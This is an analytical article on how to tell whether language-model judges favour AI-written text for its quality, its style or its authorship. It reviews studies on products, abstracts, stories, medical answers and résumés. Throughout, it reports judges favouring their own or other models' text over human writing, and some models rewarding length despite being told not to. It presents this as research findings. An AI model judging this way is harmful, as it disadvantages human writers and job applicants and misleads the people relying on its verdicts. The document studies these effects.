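# Quality or authorship bias: how to tell why language models prefer AI-written text

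## Why a preference for AI text is not yet evidence of bias

Large language models (LLMs) now grade text as well as write it. Researchers call a model a judge when they ask it which of two texts is better, such as two answers to a question or two summaries of an article, and they call the practice LLM-as-a-judge. When a person wrote one of the texts and a model wrote the other, judges often pick the model's. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found this with descriptions of products, academic papers and films, and *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found it with summaries.

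A language model may prefer AI-written text because that text is better, in which case it is judging correctly. Or it may be responding to something unrelated to quality, such as a phrase typical of AI or a sign of who the author is. Either could lead to the same choices, so counting how often the model chooses AI text cannot show which explanation is right.

### How a model judges

In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains both texts, and the model answers with the label of the one it prefers. Researchers with access to the model's output probabilities can also use the probability of each label to measure how confident the model is in its choice. They usually summarize many such choices as the AI preference rate, the share of human-versus-AI pairs in which the model picks the AI-written text or the item that text describes. A model with no preference would score 50%.

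The alternative is numerical scoring, in which the model reads one text at a time and gives it a number, say from one to five. These scores can hit a ceiling. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge gave every AI-written story full marks on several measures, including originality, so those scores could not be used to rank the AI stories.

Developers use verdicts from language-model judges to fill leaderboards, pick the best of several drafts and supply the reward when training other models (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026). In a survey of 270 recruiters for US school districts, 53% said they use AI tools, and some common hiring software uses AI to match or rank candidates (Sparks, *AI Is Changing Teacher Hiring. Here’s How*, 2026). In peer review, the AAAI-26 conference also used AI, giving each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written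 review (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026), though reviewing a paper is different from choosing between papers.

### The confound

AI text differs from human text in many ways at once, and some of the differences are merits. It may be more fluent, more complete or simply longer. Laurito and colleagues found that their models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones until the prompt capped the word count. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), however, the AI-written papers were shorter than the human ones, with a more varied vocabulary and longer words. A judge that prefers AI text could be reacting to any of these differences.

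The possible causes of a preference for AI text fall into three groups. One is the quality gap, the difference between the two texts on the features that matter for the task, whoever wrote them. If an AI summary covers a point that the human summary missed, a good judge should prefer it.

A preference for AI text may also come from the style effect, the change in a judgment that AI-typical wording causes when task-relevant quality is equal. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers with equal content, one of them elaborated, and chose the elaborated answer every time. But it marked answers down when the padding was obvious filler, so apparent substance seems to matter more than length. One can object that a better-presented answer is a better answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) offers a rough test of that objection for markdown,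 the markup used for headings and bullet points, by comparing LLM judges with human readers. On the same 30 pairs, four of five judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the human readers did. There were only two readers, one of them an author of the study, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The line between style and quality also depends on the task and on what one means by bias.

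The remaining cause is authorship itself. A judge may learn who the author is from a label. The label effect is how much a stated author changes the judgment of identical text. A judge may also recognise the author from the text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those of two other models and people. Recognition is hard to study because it depends on wording. Removing the AI style also removes the clues to authorship, so if the preference then drops, either the style or the recognised authorship could have caused the preference.

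### A model of the choice

A little algebra makes the problem exact. Statisticians have long modelled paired comparisons with a logistic curve, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, apply it to judges with two terms, a quality gap and a bias. Splitting the bias into style and authorship gives:

P(choose AI) = logistic(b × Q + s × S + a × A)

Here Q is the quality gap in favour of the AI text, S is how much more typical of AI its style is, and A marks whether the judge has information about who wrote it. The weights (b, s and a) measure how strongly the judge responds to Q, S and A. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, about 1.39 becomes 80%, and about 2.20 becomes 90%.

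Several invented judges can each have an AI preference rate of 80% for different reasons. The first responds to quality alone, with b × Q at 1.39 and the other terms at zero. The second compares equally good texts and responds to style, with s × S at 1.39. The table adds a judge that responds only to a stated author and one for which quality and style contribute 0.69 each.

| Invented judge responds to | Original pairs | Quality made equal | Style made equal | Label removed |
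|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Style only | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Stated author only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Quality and style equally | 80% | 67% | 67% | 80% |

The four judges look identical on the original pairs, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing one term and leaving the others alone. For the judge in the last row, equalising quality lowers the preference from 80% to 67%, a fall of 13 points, and then equalising style lowers it to 50%, a fall of 17. If the experimenter equalises style first, style accounts for the 13 points and quality for the 17. So even someone who knows every weight cannot give a single figure for how many percentage points of a preference come from style.

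Xu and colleagues prove that no amount of data can separate the effect of quality from the effect of style without an experiment. If quality is measured in units that make b equal to 1, raising the assumed quality of every AI text by some amount and lowering the assumed effect of style by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, ordinary comparisons gave no information about how much of the preference came from quality and how much from style, even when 26 times as many were collected. Showing judges terse and elaborated versions of the same content did help, because content cannot explain a preference between them.

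The result also undercuts the common fix of adding length or formatting to the statistical model as a control. This assumes that length is unrelated to quality, which is only sometimes true. On a set of test pairs built so that the worse answer looks attractive, Xu and colleagues used human verdicts to fit a correction for length and format, and the judge's agreement with those verdicts rose from 58% to 86%. But on a collection of machine summaries where people scored the longer ones higher, a length correction that didn't use human verdicts made the ranking worse, because it removed real differences in quality along with the bias.

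### Self-preference is a separate claim

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own output over text from other models or people. Family preference extends this to models from the same developer. The idea of self-preference is about as old as the use of language models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called it "self-enhancement bias" but had too little data to determine whether it existed.

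Self-preference is easily confused with a general preference for AI text, but neither establishes the other. A judge that picked AI text over human text 80% of the time, whether the AI text came from its own model or any other, would have a strong preference for AI text but no special preference for its own. Another judge might pick its own text over other models' text 70% of the time, yet pick human text over its own in 60% of pairs. That judge would favour itself among models but show no preference for AI text over human text. An experiment that compares a judge's own text only with human text can't distinguish the two preferences, which is why *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) measures self-preference against human writers and against other models separately.

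Real judges can look much like the first of these. Fang and colleagues found that judges preferred other models' summaries to human ones of about the same length, even when the summariser had only one billion parameters. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed data from Laurito and colleagues, in which five models each wrote descriptions and each chose between them and human ones. He tested whether models picked their own text more often than the text's general appeal and the judge's general leaning toward AI would predict. The estimated excess was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, at rates between 77% and 95%. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute his figures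 from public counts. The figures are compatible with a self-preference of about three points, and they cover only five models from 2024 or earlier.

When a model does prefer its own answers, quality is again a confound, because a strong model's answers may be better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, prove a version of the identification problem for this case. If every text and every judge comes from one of two model families, a difference in quality between the families can exactly cancel their preferences for their own text, and no number of verdicts will reveal it. Adding a judge from a third family can solve this problem.

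Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference and self-recognition so that a model can prefer its own text without being able to identify it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests this could happen if a model treats a certain style as good, and so both writes in it and rewards it.

### What the order of the texts can hide

Judges also show a position effect, a tendency to choose the first or the second option regardless of its content. This effect is unrelated to authorship but can still ruin a measurement of authorship bias. Suppose a judge has no preference for AI text but automatically chooses the first option in 80% of comparisons, and the experimenter always puts the AI text first. The AI text wins all of those comparisons and half of the rest, so the measured AI preference rate is 90%.

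The standard remedy is order swapping: the experimenter runs each pair twice, once in each order. This removes the false preference, and brings in an error in the other direction, for which Laurito and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let the judge again take the first option automatically 80% of the time, and in the remaining 20% let it choose the AI text nine times in ten. With both orders run, the AI text comes first in half of the automatic choices, so the observed rate is

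0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58.

Here the position effect has shrunk a 90% preference to 58%. When the orders are balanced, a position effect can hide a preference for AI text but cannot create one, so a rate near 50% is weak evidence that a judge has no preference.

The size of the position effect varies widely between judges. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed its verdict in 25% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Some newer models still show the effect. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored whichever text came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position effect. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), the eight judges did not pick the same text after a swap in 31% of cases on average.

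Researchers disagree about what to do with verdicts that flip when the two texts swap places. Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's confidence over the two orders. Liu and colleagues show that averaging still understates how strongly a judge responds to quality. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time will look only about 36% as responsive as it is. Fang and colleagues count flipped verdicts as ties. Dropping them would recover the 90% in the example above, but would leave only a fifth of the pairs. Those pairs are probably unrepresentative, since Fang and colleagues found that verdicts depended on order most when the two summaries were most alike.

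### Designs that separate the causes

Swapping the order of two texts controls for position but does not separate the effects of quality, style and authorship. To separate them, an experimenter can show the same pairs to people who do not know who wrote them, and compare how often these people and the judge prefer the AI text. Matched pairs, such as two résumés that state the same facts in different writers' words, aim to bring the quality gap close to zero. A content-preserving rewrite changes a text's style and tries to keep its substance, so a changed verdict suggests that the wording affected the judge. On tasks with an answer key, the experimenter can check whether the answer the judge favoured was correct. Without a key, the pooled scores of other models can be used instead, but this requires trusting those models. A narrower test uses only wrong answers and checks whether a judge accepts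 its own errors more often than other models' errors. When the text stays the same and only the stated author changes, as in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), quality and style cannot explain a difference in the verdict.

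## Human choosers as the baseline: products, papers and films

If models prefer AI text because it is better, people who don't know who wrote it should tend to prefer it too. Laurito and colleagues tested this by having language models and research assistants choose between items based on human and AI descriptions. They treat the difference between the two groups' rates of preferring AI descriptions as evidence of bias.

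### How the experiments worked

The human texts were 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the competing texts, and the same five models made the choices.

The writing models had different information in each experiment. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, leaving out the sales language. The writing model then received the list and the product's title, but not the human description. Its instruction, quoted in the 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues, asked for an advertising description that would attract buyers. For papers, the model read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the same length as the original. For films, the model received only the title and the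 year.

Laurito and colleagues modeled the selection prompts on requests that someone might make to an AI assistant. They asked the models which product a client should choose, and demanded a decision even if the two were functionally the same. They also asked which of two papers belonged in a literature review with room for only one, and which film to recommend for purchase. The models were therefore choosing between the things described rather than grading the writing. The models answered in ordinary prose, and a second query extracted the number of the chosen option. Laurito and colleagues excluded answers that made no clear choice. They ran every pair in both orders, but a position effect can still pull a model's rate toward 50%.

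The researchers found 13 human research assistants through an online job board, six for each dataset. The assistants compared human texts with texts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, without knowing which was which, and could say they had no preference.

| Items | Author of the AI text | People choosing AI | Models choosing AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
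| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The models' rates are above 50% in all six rows, but only the human column shows where the models favored AI text more than people did. People preferred the human-written product descriptions, while the models preferred the AI ones. With GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, people also leaned toward the AI text, which Laurito and colleagues had not expected, but the models leaned further. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, the models favored the AI text no more than people did.

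The product gap appears in all five models. Żatuchin compared each model's rate with the human rate for each of the two AI authors, and the model's rate was 26 to 59 points higher in all ten comparisons. There is no human rate for text by Llama, Mixtral or Qwen, so nobody knows whether people would have liked those models' descriptions better.

### From a gap to a bias

Laurito and colleagues infer bias from the gap. Their reasoning has four premises:

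1. The two texts in a pair present the same item with equivalent content.
2. If AI prose contained valid evidence that an item is better, people choosing blind would respond to that evidence too. Their AI preference rate is therefore an upper limit on what quality can explain.
3. The research assistants' choices are a good enough estimate of that limit.
4. The models chose AI-described items more often than the assistants did.

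Something other than quality therefore explains why models choose AI text more often than people do. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely cause is a halo effect, in which AI prose makes a model rate whatever it describes more highly. They treat the human rate as an upper limit on the effect of quality because AI prose may also sway people regardless of quality. Subtracting the human rate from the model rate removes that influence too, leaving the part of the preference found only in models.

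Five of the table's six rows support the fourth premise. The other three are less certain and fail in different places.

It is most plausible that the human and AI texts have equivalent content when they describe products, because the AI description draws on facts from the human one. Even so, their tone differed. In early trials, Laurito and colleagues noticed that AI descriptions written to attract buyers were overstated compared with the human ones. A person may discount exaggerated claims that influence a model's choice. If so, the models made a real mistake by not discounting the exaggeration, but equally exaggerated descriptions by a human copywriter might have had the same effect.

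With papers, a model that has read the full text can mention a result that the human abstract leaves out. Films are the weakest case, because a model that knows only a title and a year must recall the plot from its training data or invent one, so the two summaries may describe different events. The summaries also differ in purpose, since a Wikipedia editor is trying to record a plot, not sell a film. The human comparison helps because the human assistants read the same summaries and could respond to the same differences. It does not solve the problem, because people and models may prefer different plots, which could produce a 12-point gap even if AI prose had no effect.

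### How much six people can show

Laurito and colleagues call their human test small, preliminary and not definitive. The six human assistants for each dataset together made hundreds of choices, but those choices were not independent. An assistant who dislikes advertising language will repeatedly reject AI product descriptions, and those rejections reflect that assistant's taste more than the preferences of people in general.

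Statisticians handle this by widening the margin of error. If n is the number of choices, m the number per person, p the observed rate and ρ the correlation between two choices by the same person, then the 95% margin with six people is roughly

2.57 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The last factor corrects for repeated choices by the same person. The 2.57 replaces the usual 1.96 because six people give only a rough idea of how much people differ. For GPT-4's abstracts, the human rate is 61%, and the assistants in the preprint made 279 choices, or about 46 each. The margin would be 6 points if those choices were independent, but it is 18 points with a modest correlation of 0.1. The table gives margins for the other products and papers, calculated the same way from the published rates and the preprint's counts, which may differ a little from the final ones.

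| Items and author of the AI text | Human rate | Range if choices are independent | Range if ρ = 0.1 | Models' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 30–42% | 18–54% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 24–34% | 13–45% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 55–67% | 43–79% | 78% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 43–55% | 31–67% | 60% |

The gap between models and humans clearly holds for products, but it might not hold for papers, since both model rates now fall inside the human range. The result for papers depends on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.02, the human range for GPT-4's abstracts would be 51% to 71%, and the models' rate of 78% would be outside it.

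The "no preference" option also makes the human and model rates harder to compare. In the preprint, the human rates count answers of no preference in the total, whereas the models' rates leave out unclear answers. The published human rate for GPT-3.5's product descriptions is 29%, the same as in the preprint, so the published rates may well follow the same rule. If so, they understate people's preference for AI text relative to the models'. Assuming the same proportions of undecided answers as in the preprint, leaving those answers out would raise the human rate for GPT-4's abstracts from 61% to about 67%, and for GPT-3.5's from 49% to about 57%, which is only 3 points below the models' rate. The product rates would rise by 3 or 4 points.

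### Is the human rate really an upper limit?

Even a very large human sample would leave the upper-limit premise in doubt, because a rate measures consistency as well as preference. Suppose that GPT-4's abstracts are slightly better than the human ones and that nothing else affects anyone's choice. In the previous section's model of choice, P = logistic(b × Q), a human rate of 61% means that b × Q is 0.45, and a model rate of 78% means that it is 1.27. The quality gap Q is the same for both, so the models would be responding to it 2.8 times as strongly. People who skim, or who are tired after dozens of abstracts, choose more randomly, which moves their rate closer to 50%. An unbiased judge who always recognised the better abstract would have an AI preference rate of 100%, however small the difference in quality.

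This could explain the gaps for GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, where people and models lean the same way. It cannot explain the gap for products, because people chose the AI descriptions less than 50% of the time and models chose them more than 50% of the time, and extra consistency would not reverse a preference.

Quality can explain the product results only if the models noticed merits that people missed or disliked. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues allow that models may be "superhuman" shoppers, but they consider a bias more likely. Their doubt seems reasonable, because both descriptions were of the same product, so a model could at most detect that one description was clearer or fuller.

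People may also judge a text less favourably because it sounds AI-written. Laurito's assistants did not know who wrote the texts, but they may have guessed. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language-technology researchers on texts in nine languages. They told human from AI text with 87.6% accuracy on average. Ten of them also said which texts they preferred. On Chinese essays and answers to questions, where they almost always recognised the author, they generally preferred the human text. On Russian news, the reader who identified every author correctly preferred human text, and two less accurate readers preferred AI text. Wang and colleagues suspect a social bias toward human authors. If Laurito's assistants had such a bias, their rate of choosing AI text would be too low to serve as an upper limit.

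But recognition and quality are hard to separate here. The same readers found the human essays more coherent and sincere, and described the AI essays as wordy and shallow, faults that could both reveal the author and make the essay worse. The evidence that people favour AI text when they cannot identify it is also weaker than it seems. On the datasets where recognition was harder, readers chose AI text at least two-thirds of the time, but their options were one human text, two AI versions or none of them, so someone picking a text at random would also have chosen AI two-thirds of the time.

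### The argument over what the gap means

Yu (2025) raised two of these doubts in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the study. He suggested that the models might be responding to surface regularities of style rather than to AI authorship itself. He also thought that human texts, especially those by amateurs, might be less polished, so part of the preference would reflect a real difference in quality. He asked for expert-written texts and a more diverse group of human raters.

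In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts typically write two of the three kinds of human text. Online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and researchers work hard on their abstracts. Volunteers write the third kind, Wikipedia's film summaries, but many other sites use these summaries, so Kulveit and colleagues consider them a sensible human alternative. They accepted that style could be the cause but argued that this makes little difference, because a model that treats a style of prose as evidence for a better product is still reasoning badly, and people who write without AI still lose out. They agreed that the study needs larger and more varied groups of raters.

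Their main answer on quality is to define AI–AI bias as the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's, with the human assistants' opinions as the ground truth. They argue that without a human standard, the meaning of "effective" writing is unclear, because writing that works only on AI agents would also count. This is a good reason to care about the gap, but it doesn't show that the models are mistaken. It assumes that people's choices are right, which is the point in dispute. That assumption is close to true for a shopping assistant, since a recommendation the client would reject is a poor one. But a literature review should favor the more useful paper, and six people reading abstracts can easily be wrong about which one that is.

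Laurito and colleagues also say they cannot tell what kind of bias they found. Human texts sometimes contain signs of the writer's class, nationality or ethnicity, and AI texts mostly do not. A model with ordinary social prejudices might mark down those human texts and so appear to favour AI. Separating this effect from a bias towards AI text itself would require human texts sorted by such signs, which the study did not have.

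### Newer models

All five models in the study are old. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and the most recent of the others came out in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the three experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. Żatuchin's October 2026 paper reanalyses the original choices rather than collecting new ones.

Models do not strongly prefer AI text in every kind of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models compared literary passages without being told who wrote them, and chose the AI passages between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time in three versions of the experiment.

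*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, reports a different result for short stories. The researchers took 100 human stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a prompt, and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. Llama 3.3 70B rated the stories, as did 115 people, who gave 441 sets of ratings. The people and the model scored 11 qualities of each story from one to five, without being told who wrote it. The table shows the average scores for six of the qualities.

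| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

People rated the two sets of stories about equally. The only statistically significant differences were in elaboration and authenticity, and both favoured AI. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. The researchers conclude that the judge is strongly biased toward AI stories.

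The averages support this more for some qualities than for others. On novelty, the judge put the AI stories 0.70 points ahead and people put them 0.15 ahead. On surprise, people preferred the human stories by 0.13 and the judge preferred the AI stories by the same amount. On overall creativity, the judge favoured the AI stories by 0.10 and people favoured them by 0.11. The judge's difference is statistically significant because its scores hardly vary. It gave a five to every AI story and nearly every human one. That ceiling may hide a larger preference, but it isn't evidence of one. People's ratings don't establish that the stories were equally creative either. Going by the study's standard errors, the gap in those ratings could be anywhere from about 0.14 in favour of the human stories to 0.36 in favour of the AI ones.

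The stories were not matched either. The human and AI authors wrote to different prompts, so one set may have had better premises. Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could read every story in Italian translation. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, so anyone who read those translations was rating human plots in AI-worded prose. That could make the two sets seem more alike than they were.

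The judge's scores also matched people's poorly on the human stories alone. The rank correlation was 0.01 for surprise and 0.31 for elaboration, which was the best match. People tended to call a story creative when they found it novel, original and surprising, whereas the judge's creativity scores followed elaboration most closely. The judge may therefore prefer AI stories partly because they contain a lot of detail. This would be a style effect if the detail adds nothing to a story, but a difference in standards if it does.

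### Which people should set the baseline?

Experts are the obvious human baseline for tasks that need specialist knowledge. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six Rwandan doctors and five models rated answers to health workers' questions, some written by local clinicians and the rest by AI. The doctors strongly preferred the human answers, whose odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times those of the AI answers. The models showed a much weaker preference for answers from their own families, with odds ratios of 1.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.23 for GPT-5. MedGemma, a medical model, rated its own family's answers slightly lower than the rest.

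If the doctors are the standard, a model that rated human and AI answers equally would count as biased toward AI. That label may be right, since local clinicians may know which treatments a rural clinic can provide. But the doctors may instead favor their colleagues' way of writing out of loyalty. Williams and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is correct, and they warn that agreement with people may be a poor measure of quality because medicine often has no agreed correct answer.

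The comparison with the doctors was more informative about length. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 for both the doctors and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the prompt included an instruction not to reward length. AI answers are often long, so this difference alone could make some models, but not GPT-5, prefer AI text more strongly than people do.

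Lay readers suit tasks with a general audience, such as stories or films, but a small group of them can give an unstable baseline. Even the doctors agreed with each other only modestly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while pairs of models scored 0.53. A different six people could produce a noticeably different human rate, though the model rate might not change much if other models were used.

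For an AI assistant, the most relevant human choosers are its users. Laurito and colleagues note that their research assistants were not actual users, and in the Rwandan study, the health workers who would have to act on the answers did not rate them. Someone spending their own money has more reason than a paid rater to read a product description carefully. Users can also say later whether they were happy with what they bought, which tests a recommendation more directly than asking another group which description they liked.

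Knowing a subject is also different from recognising AI prose. A doctor can spot a wrong dose without recognising a chatbot's style, while a language-technology researcher may recognise the style but know little about medicine. To separate the effects of these two kinds of knowledge, an experimenter could recruit raters who know the subject and, after they have picked a text, ask them which one they think a model wrote. If raters who guessed correctly chose the AI text much less often than those who guessed wrong, a reaction to AI authorship would probably be lowering the human rate, and the gap between people and models would overstate the models' bias.

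## Matched pairs: résumés with the same facts and different writers

Matched pairs are another way to deal with the quality gap, and job applications suit them because two writers can describe the same person. Xu, Li and Jiang used this approach in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, with 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before language models came into wide use.

### What the judges read

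The researchers changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models each read a résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one. It saw the two in random order, without the rest of the résumé.

The paired summaries often contain different facts, although Xu, Li and Jiang say they differ only in how they express the same information. In one example, the human-written summary mentions customer service, a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same person lists a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and jobs as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The researchers asked which candidate's résumé was stronger and didn't say that both described one person. A sensible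 recruiter who saw only these two summaries might well pick GPT-4o's.

The word limit also failed to equalise length within pairs. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o-mini's shortest summary has 49 words, while half of the human summaries have 50 or fewer, so the AI summary was longer in roughly half of the pairs or more. GPT-4o-mini's summaries also included numbers more often than the human ones (49% versus 37%).

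### Two definitions of bias

Xu, Li and Jiang borrow two measures from research on algorithmic fairness, which usually compares groups such as men and women. Here the groups are texts by the judge and texts by someone else. The first measure, statistical parity, is the difference between the rates at which the judge selects each group:

bias = P(chosen | judge's own text) − P(chosen | other text).

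Every pair contains one text of each kind, so a judge that picks its own text with probability p has a bias of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. GPT-4o chose its own summary over the human one in 98.8% of pairs, which gives a bias of 97.6%. A bias of 50% corresponds to an AI preference rate of 75%. The paper's bias figures are differences in percentage points, although it describes them as how much "more likely" a judge is to choose its own text.

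The second measure, equal opportunity, counts only texts that deserved to win:

bias = P(chosen | own text, and it is better) − P(chosen | other text, and it is better).

A judge that always picks the better text scores zero, and so does one that picks it 80% of the time whoever wrote it. A judge that always picks its own text scores 100%. A quality gap can still show up as bias on this measure. Suppose the AI summary, when better, is much better, and an unbiased judge picks it 95% of the time. If the human summary, when better, is only slightly better, the same judge may pick it 60% of the time, and its measured bias will be 35%.

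### Matching and statistical control

To use the second measure, the researchers need to know which summary is better. They estimate this in two ways, with a regression and with human ratings.

The regression is a form of statistical control. Matching makes texts alike before the judge reads them, whereas control measures how the texts differ and estimates what the judge would choose if they didn't. Two summaries of the same candidate are well matched on everything about the person, but they still differ in what they mention and how well they read, so the regression has to adjust for those differences.

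An invented example shows how much the answer can depend on the controls. A judge picks the AI summary in 90% of pairs, which is 2.20 in log odds, the units used in the logistic model of choice. In a typical pair, 0.80 of this comes from useful facts that the human left out, 0.60 from clearer sentences, 0.50 from stock phrases such as "results-driven", and 0.30 from the judge recognising the author. Because these amounts vary from pair to pair, a regression can estimate them.

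| Differences the researcher controls for | Log odds left | Estimated AI preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 90% |
| Facts | 1.40 | 80% |
| Facts and clarity | 0.80 | 69% |
| Facts, clarity and stock phrases | 0.30 | 57% |

Which estimate is relevant depends on the question. An applicant deciding whether to use AI needs the 90% figure, since it doesn't matter to them why the AI summary wins. Someone asking whether the judge rewards anything besides quality needs the 69% figure. The 57% figure is the effect of recognised authorship alone.

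With too few controls, part of the quality gap is counted as bias. A researcher who controls for clarity but can't measure the missing facts gets an estimate of 1.60, or 83%, which is too high. Too many controls make the estimate too low. If the clarity score also rises whenever a summary uses stock phrases, controlling for it can remove the style effect along with the difference in clarity, and the estimate then falls toward 57%.

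### What "content quality is controlled" means

Xu, Li and Jiang use a conditional logistic regression, which compares the two summaries within each pair:

log odds of choosing own summary = β + the sum of (weight × difference) over all measured features.

The coefficient β is the preference that remains when the two summaries score the same on every feature. For GPT-4o it is 2.305, which corresponds to choosing its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%, a bias of 82%.

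Most of the features come from LIWC, a program that counts words by category. They include length, long words, pronouns, the balance of verbs and adjectives, and scores for analytical thinking, confidence, authenticity and emotional tone. Two more features, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, measure how closely the summary resembles the rest of the résumé. BERTScore compares meanings, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share. Comparing within pairs removes only what the two summaries have in common, such as the candidate's career, although the researchers say it absorbs all quality differences specific to a pair.

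These controls risk both errors from the invented example. Long words and a confident tone are part of what makes prose sound like AI, so controlling for them may remove some of the style effect and make the estimate too low. But no feature records whether a summary mentions a degree or a second language, and the two similarity scores capture this only roughly, so differences in content could also make the estimate too high.

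The table shows each judge's bias toward its own text over human text. The last column comes from a follow-up test in which the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one.

| Judge | New summary, no controls | New summary, with controls | Polished summary, no controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 82% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 79% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 78% | 79% |
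| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 72% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 68% | 88% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93% | 67% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 12% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3% | −1% | −11% |

The paper's headline bias range of 67% to 82% covers the first six judges and corresponds to AI preference rates of about 83% to 91%. An earlier version of the paper reported 68% to 88%. GPT-4o's choices were the same in both versions, but a different set of controls lowered its measured bias from 88% to 82%.

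The published tables also raise doubt about how much of the preference the controls removed. GPT-4o's uncontrolled rate of 98.8% is 4.41 in log odds, and its coefficient with controls is 2.305, about half. For all nine judges, the coefficient is within about 13% of half the uncontrolled log odds. The controls are unlikely to have removed the same share of GPT-4o's huge preference and Llama 3.2 1B's tiny one. Standardising a yes-or-no variable would produce this pattern, because the two texts in a pair would then differ by two units instead of one, which halves the coefficient.

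The standard errors also suggest that the software rescaled the authorship variable. With 2,245 pairs and authorship coded as zero or one, the standard error of β should be at least about 0.042, but for Llama 3.2 1B it is 0.030. If the software did rescale the variable, the correct bias for GPT-4o with controls is 98%, not 82%, and the other judges also end up within about five points of their uncontrolled figures. The controls would then explain almost none of the preference over human text. This is an inference from the tables, and it wouldn't rule out a quality gap, since the controls barely measure which facts a summary includes.

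### What the human ratings add

For the second estimate, Xu, Li and Jiang hired 18 people through the research platform Prolific. Three people rated each of six kinds of comparison, and each person saw 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. They scored both summaries in each pair for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, then picked the better one.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human ones. The earlier version reports this as a bias of 100% for all three, but warns that it comes from only 30 rated pairs. The result adds little to the uncontrolled rates, because a judge that picks its own text 98% of the time has a better than even chance of doing so in all 30 pairs. Only the pairs where people preferred the human summary are informative, and these are only some of the 30. If there were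 ten such pairs, a judge that chose the better human summary a quarter of the time would still choose its own in all ten about 6% of the time.

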